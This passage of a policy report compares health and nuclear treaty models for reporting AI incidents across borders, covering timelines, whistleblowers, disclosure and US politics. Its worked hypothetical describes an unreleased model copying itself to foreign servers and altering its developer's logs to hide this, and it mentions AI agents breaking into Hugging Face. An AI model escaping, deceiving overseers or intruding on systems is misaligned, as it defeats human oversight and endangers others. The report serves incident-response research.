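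The final report, published in September 2024, was more cautious. It recommended the scientific panel and global dialogue that the UN has since created. It treated a stronger agency, with powers to monitor and enforce, as an option for later if the risks became serious enough.

Also in September 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In their statement, they called for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that countries adopt basic measures, including model registration, disclosure and "tripwires", which are warning signs agreed in advance. Tripwires resemble Gomez and colleagues' immediate triggers. The statement did not specify whether the body could make a warning public.

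The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, has proposed three terms that such a body could use. Gomez and colleagues describe an incident as limited and recoverable, an emergency as faster-moving and needing urgent intervention, and a crisis as causing large-scale harm, often across borders. Governments could attach different duties to each level, which would avoid the all-or-nothing choice that has caused problems for WHO.

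MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes Xi Jinping in 2026 calling for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI. He also called for a global governance framework based on consensus. A body that needs consensus would struggle to publish anything that China or the United States wanted to keep confidential.

### Publishing over a government's objection

WHO named Tanzania in a public notice although Tanzania denied having Ebola. No AI proposal described here expressly gives an international body a comparable power. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let institutes pause a company's work, and MIRI's draft would let inspectors look for hidden work, but neither is a power to warn the public. Most of the proposals do not address publication.

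| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Unofficial sources | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez and colleagues | Mostly developers | Not settled | Eight criteria | Yes, including incident databases | Not settled |
| Elmgren and Koh | The US or Chinese government | The other government | Urgent, large-scale danger to life or property | No express role | No provision |
| Godek and Elmgren | The US or Chinese government | The other government | For the two countries to agree | Industry takes part in working groups | No provision |
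| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Companies, through audits | Network of AI safety institutes | Computing power above a threshold | No clear role | No express power over incidents |
| CIGI framework convention | Left to later agreements | Left to later agreements | Left to later agreements | Left to later agreements | Left to later agreements |
| MIRI draft treaty | Governments and whistleblowers | New technical body | Suspected violation | Yes | No express power over incidents |
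| UN advisory body, interim report | Not settled | Future international institutions | Not settled | Suggested WHO's surveillance as a model | Not settled |

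## Would the health and nuclear models work for AI incidents?

Either model would probably get more warnings across borders than current law does. Rules copied from the nuclear convention would be faster when a government is willing to report, while rules copied from the International Health Regulations (IHR) would work better when a government is unwilling. Both would work poorly for an incident that can be seen only in a company's logs, and neither would guarantee that the public hears about it.

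### One escape under three sets of rules

Suppose a frontier developer in California discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented servers in Chile and Malaysia and altered the company's logs to hide the copying. Nobody is hurt. At 3 p.m. the company sends a confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

For the two copied treaties, we also assume that an international AI agency exists, with the powers of either WHO or the IAEA, and that US law requires California to pass such reports to Washington within two hours. The second assumption is generous, because when the United States accepted the IHR, it reserved the right to apply them in line with its federal system, which leaves many powers to the states.

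| Hours after discovery | Present California law | Rules copied from the IHR | Rules copied from the nuclear convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | California receives the report | California receives the report | California receives the report |
| 8 | California may tell Washington | Washington receives the report and starts to assess it | Washington receives the report |
| 10 | No further duty to tell anyone | Assessment continues | Washington notifies Chile, Malaysia and the agency |
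| 11 | | Assessment continues | The agency informs every member government |
| 56 | | Time limit for the assessment | |
| 80 | | Time limit for notifying the agency | |
| 86 | | The agency confirms the spread and informs governments in confidence | |

The 48 hours for assessment and the 24 hours for notification come from the IHR. The other intervals are invented.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers this escape only because the model deceived its developer, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model had copied itself openly, the company would not have had to report it. The office must review the report once it arrives, but can then take no further action. New York and the EU might receive reports of their own, but nobody has a duty to warn Chile or Malaysia.

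Under the rules copied from the IHR, the agency generally cannot share Washington's notification until one of the four conditions in Article 11 holds. One condition is confirmed international spread, which is easy to meet here because the agency only has to confirm the two copies abroad. It could presumably ask Chile and Malaysia to check the servers first, since WHO may use confidential notifications for verification. Article 11 also says WHO should give governments information that might help them prevent similar incidents. This could be more useful for AI than for disease, because other companies may be testing similar agents behind similar barriers.

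The system modelled on the nuclear rules is 75 hours faster in this example. If the AI copies doubled every day, the original two would have become about three by hour 11 and 24 by hour 86. The comparison slightly overstates the nuclear rules' advantage, because the IHR's time limits are maximums and a worried government could notify the agency at hour 10 under either treaty.

Now suppose the company assures the US government that it has deleted both copies, and the government decides that the escape does not matter abroad. Under an AI system modelled on the nuclear one, the report would go no further. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) lets the country responsible judge whether a radioactive release could be significant for others, and gives the IAEA no power to question a government that has reported nothing.

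Under rules copied from the IHR, an engineer at the Malaysian hosting company who notices a strange customer can write to the agency. The agency must then ask Washington, which has 24 hours to reply. Malaysia must also tell the agency, as far as practicable, within 24 hours of finding evidence that the danger came from abroad. If Washington refuses the agency's help and the risk is large enough, the agency should warn other governments.

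None of the three sets of rules guarantees that the public would be told by Friday. Under AI rules copied from the IHR, the agency could publish what Washington told it if the news was already out or if the agency's head declared an emergency. Under AI rules copied from the nuclear model, any government that received the notice could publish it, apart from details given in confidence.

### Who could see the copies from outside

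Disease outbreaks and nuclear releases can be detected without an official report. Sick people go to clinics, and air filters across Europe picked up ruthenium-106 in 2017. An AI model running on a rented server, however, may look like any other customer's workload. The main advantage of the International Health Regulations (IHR) is that WHO can use unofficial sources, so a similar system for AI would be much less useful if there were no such sources.

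AI incidents leave some traces that can be detected. Hugging Face noticed its own intruder, and outside researchers found traces of AI agents on government websites. Cloud companies can see who pays, how hard the chips are working and how much data moves. The weights of a frontier model may take up a terabyte or more, which is hard to move without leaving a record, but someone has to check that record to notice the transfer.

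Employees are probably the best source, but the law protects them only in part. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects their reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. An engineer who wrote to an international agency or the Malaysian government would not have this protection, and a treaty copied from the IHR would not add it.

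Unofficial sources would therefore mostly catch incidents that affect computers outside the company, which are also the incidents other countries most urgently need to hear about. Sabotage by a model inside its own company could stay hidden for much longer, and the agency would not know to ask about it.

### Logs that belong to companies

Private companies run many nuclear plants, including Fukushima, and the nuclear convention expressly covers accidents at facilities of companies under a state's jurisdiction. The government has the duty to notify and is responsible for making sure it finds out about accidents. This precedent weakens the objection that health and nuclear rules don't suit AI because they bind governments, while private firms hold the evidence of AI incidents.

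Governments license and inspect nuclear plants, but few have comparable access to AI companies. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes to fix this at national level. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. The company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.

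This definition works fairly well for the hypothetical escape. If the company had claimed that its monitors would catch a model copying itself, the altered logs would clearly weaken that claim. Nobody would have to wait for an injury or decide whether the risk of catastrophe was "materially" higher. The agency could also examine the model and its documentation, find the cause, and require other developers to fix the same weakness.

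Ortega's proposal has two weaknesses. First, the company writes its own case, so vague claims would produce few reportable incidents unless the agency could reject those claims. Second, the proposal covers only publicly released models, which excludes the unreleased model in the example. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and that extension looks necessary after the Hugging Face break-in, in which an internal prototype played the main part.

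### What an alert could give away

Publishing how a model escaped may help someone free another model, or help a later model escape, whereas publishing the location of an outbreak does not help the virus spread. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for exempting incident reports from the public records law, saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response.

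The software industry has dealt with this problem for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a date for publication, so that the maker can't put off acting on the report indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

The software industry's practice of disclosing weaknesses after a fixed deadline only partly suits AI incidents. A software maker can usually release a fix, but an AI developer may have no complete fix for a model's bad behaviour, and nobody can recall weights that are already public. A fixed deadline could therefore expose a weakness before it is fixed. A weakness in widely used cryptography, such as those found in 2026, could take years to remove from every bank and ministry.

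Partial disclosure is more promising. In the invented case, a notice to cloud companies could give the network addresses, the size of the weights file and the pattern of payments, but leave out the method of escape. Even then, an AI agent with internet access could read the notice and move to another server, a risk that health officials never face. So the cloud companies should get the notice first, and the public perhaps a day later, once the companies have searched their machines.

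The nuclear rules would need a change to work for AI incidents. Under Article 4, any party to the convention can ask the IAEA for the fuller account of an accident, which includes its known or suspected cause. Sharing the cause of a reactor accident is mostly harmless, but an account of how an AI model escaped may include working instructions for repeating the escape, and some of the governments entitled to request it employ hackers. An AI treaty could give every government the short first notice and reserve the technical details for countries that have a copy of the model on their territory.

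### Military systems

Governments would almost certainly exempt military AI. SB 53 already excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Similarly, when the United States accepted the health rules, it declared that it would not consider reporting a foreign health risk practicable if doing so undermined its armed forces' operations.

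Exempting military AI would leave out some of the most dangerous accidents, because an escaped military hacking agent would be even easier to mistake for an attack than an escaped civilian one. An AI treaty could at least copy the nuclear convention's voluntary reporting clause, which the five main nuclear powers promised to use for accidents with their weapons. The clause would help most when a government wanted to prove that it had not ordered an attack.

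A reporting system that exempted military AI would still cover the models that hospitals, banks and software companies use. The exemption would do more damage if a company could call an incident military because the army used the same model. It should depend on who was running the model when it went wrong.

### An agency that both Washington and Beijing would trust

WHO and the IAEA had existed for decades before their members gave them their current emergency roles. No international body has both the expertise to read an AI agent's logs and the trust of the United States and China. It is hard to imagine OpenAI's engineers explaining an unfixed weakness to an office with Chinese staff, or Chinese engineers explaining one to an office with American staff.

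How much technical expertise an AI agency would need depends on its job. The IAEA's basic job is to confirm that a message is genuine and forward it to governments. An AI agency with that job would need staff at all hours, a secure website and a current list of telephone numbers, but little understanding of the AI model involved. WHO's job is more demanding because its staff must judge which rumours to ask a country about and whether the country's answer is adequate. National laboratories give them a good deal of help, and national AI institutes could provide similar help to an AI agency.

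Existing bodies could also handle the incidents that fall within their own fields. The IHR already require WHO to tell the IAEA immediately about any notification involving the IAEA's work, and the 2024 amendments extended this duty to other international organisations. A similar rule could require that reports of a model helping someone make a virus go straight to WHO. Such a rule would not help with the escape to Chile and Malaysia, which falls outside every existing body's field.

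### Would fear of publicity silence companies?

Fear of publicity halved reporting in Danish aviation, and countries that report outbreaks risk travel bans. AI companies have an extra reason to worry about reporting, because readers could often guess which company was involved even if the agency had removed its name.

The risk of a leak could make reporting an incident more expensive than staying silent, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that publicity would cost a company $200 million in lost business and that a confidential report has a 10% chance of leaking. Reporting then has an expected cost of $20 million. Suppose also that outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering an unreported incident, in which case the company would suffer the same publicity and pay California's maximum penalty of $1 million. Silence then has an expected cost of about $10 million.

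California could make the two equal by raising the penalty to $200 million. Or outsiders could become twice as likely to find the incident, which would bring the cost of silence to about $20 million at the same penalty. The figures are invented and leave out conscience, lawsuits and the extra anger that a cover-up provokes. But they suggest that people who can expose a hidden incident may do more to encourage confidential reporting than the size of the fine. Better protection against leaks would also help.

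The objection is stronger against immediate public alerts than against either existing model, because both models let a government report in confidence and allow some information to be shared before it becomes public.

### Public alerts or private channels

The best argument for a public alert system is that it directly reaches the people who can act. In the invented escape, the person who can switch off the copy in Malaysia works for a hosting company. A warning that goes from California to Washington, then to the agency, to a Malaysian ministry and finally to that company could stall at any of four handoffs. Australia's handling of OpenAI's email in September shows how easily this happens, even in a rich country with capable officials. A public notice reaches the hosting company, the volunteer who maintains a piece of software and the hospital with no security team at the same time. It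 also reaches governments that have no AI institute or close ties to Washington.

Another advantage of public alerts is that nobody can quietly ignore them. A minister who does nothing about a confidential warning may never have to explain why.

Supporters of confidential channels can answer that companies and governments will send more warnings if they control who reads them, and can include the details that defenders need. Two governments can also set up a channel in months, without first agreeing on an agency, a budget and a definition of AI. Article 9 of the nuclear convention invites its parties to conclude such arrangements between two or more countries.

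A private channel, however, informs only the countries in it. Chile and Malaysia would learn nothing from a channel between the United States and China unless someone chose to pass the information on. The two approaches combine fairly well if the confidential stage has a time limit, without which it could easily become permanent. Affected governments and cloud companies could be told within hours, all other governments within a day or two, and the public after a fixed period, unless the agency found that publication would still help attackers.

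### Leaving incidents to each country

The US government has made the fullest case for keeping AI policy national. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House science office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local because it must serve the needs of particular people. In his view, international efforts are either symbolic or deprive countries of self-determination, and rules made in the name of safety can become tools of tyrannical control. He also cited nuclear power as a technology whose promise was wasted for decades because of fear.

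A practical argument also supports this position, and it may be the better one. Nearly all the powers that can stop an escaped model are national. Police can seize a server, a court can order a company to open its logs, and a regulator can make developers repair a shared weakness. An international agency can do none of this. Ortega bases his entire proposal on American domestic systems for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. In the table above, Chile's warning under either treaty also depends on Washington getting the report first. A country with limited money and attention might sensibly start with its own domestic system.

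But Kratsios's own figures are a reason not to rely on national handling alone. He said that American companies' leading AI platforms have a billion users, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. If a model fails, most of the people exposed will live under governments that cannot inspect the company. Under national handling, those governments get a warning only if the American authorities choose to send one. Kratsios was in New Delhi to promote American AI exports, and a promise of prompt warnings could be a selling point. Washington could write that promise into the export contracts without a new treaty.

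It is also less clear whether President Trump wants strong national rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the "bad elements" of AI needed very careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which used the White House pool's reports, he then opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) translates the same sentence as opposing "globalist" regulation. He could oppose globalist rules and still support a strict American regulator, but opposing robust rules would mean leaving incidents mostly to the companies.

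Neither version rules out incident warnings, which do not tell a company what it may build. The administration itself proposed the alert channel with China, and in the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, reported by EconoTimes, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The United States also signed the non-binding declaration at the New Delhi summit, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. So Washington might accept a narrow duty to notify, but it seems less likely to accept an agency that could question it and publish the answer.

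*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, links the American position partly to doubt that AI's risks are large enough to need global rules. If that is the main disagreement, a frightening incident might change more minds than another treaty draft would.

### Do frightening events produce agreements?

People who hope for an AI treaty often expect that a serious but survivable disaster will lead governments to negotiate. Earlier disasters give them some reason to expect this.

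| Event | International result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Voluntary IAEA safety reviews, no treaty | 3 years |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals responsible | 2 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Treaties on notification and assistance | 5 months |
| SARS, 2003 | Revised IHR | 2 years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | 6 months |
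| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | No new binding agreement | |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Amended IHR and a Pandemic Agreement | 4 and 5 years |

A binding agreement seems more likely when a competent international body already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and somebody has a workable solution ready. Chernobyl met all five conditions. The ozone hole did too, partly because the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and stopped opposing a ban. Three Mile Island harmed no other country, and the United States could change its own rules to fix most of the faults the accident revealed.

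AI meets few of the conditions on this list today. It has no equivalent of the IAEA, investigators may argue for months about whether a model, its user or a hacker caused the damage, and the two leading countries in AI are rivals.

The cases support these conclusions only loosely, though. Seven famous events are very few for testing five conditions, especially when several conditions tend to be present or absent together. Three Mile Island lacked both cross-border harm and a shared political interest, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The Ebola epidemic had a known cause, crossed borders and clearly fell within WHO's work, yet it produced no treaty. COVID-19 produced two agreements while governments were still arguing about where the virus came from, so a clear cause does not seem essential.

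The condition that governments' interests align is also close to circular, because it is easy to say that interests were aligned after governments have signed an agreement and much harder to measure this beforehand. Some agreements, such as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, did not need a disaster. Governments adopted the first treaty on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole.

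The best-supported claim is that an existing organisation saves time. In 1986 the IAEA already had guidelines to build on, as well as experts and lawyers whom both Cold War blocs knew. The treaty banning landmines still took 14 months, even though governments negotiated it unusually fast and outside the usual UN forum. This is only one comparison, however, and it is harder for governments to agree to give up weapons than to agree to send notifications.

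Weaker results can also matter later. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Nothing international came of it at first, but after Chernobyl it became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators. A modest AI arrangement that looks disappointing in 2026 could also become a model for a broader one later.

It is not yet clear whether the AI incidents of 2026 have pushed governments to set up international alerts. The United States proposed an alert channel to China two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the two governments had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI. The break-in may have sped up their efforts or made no difference.
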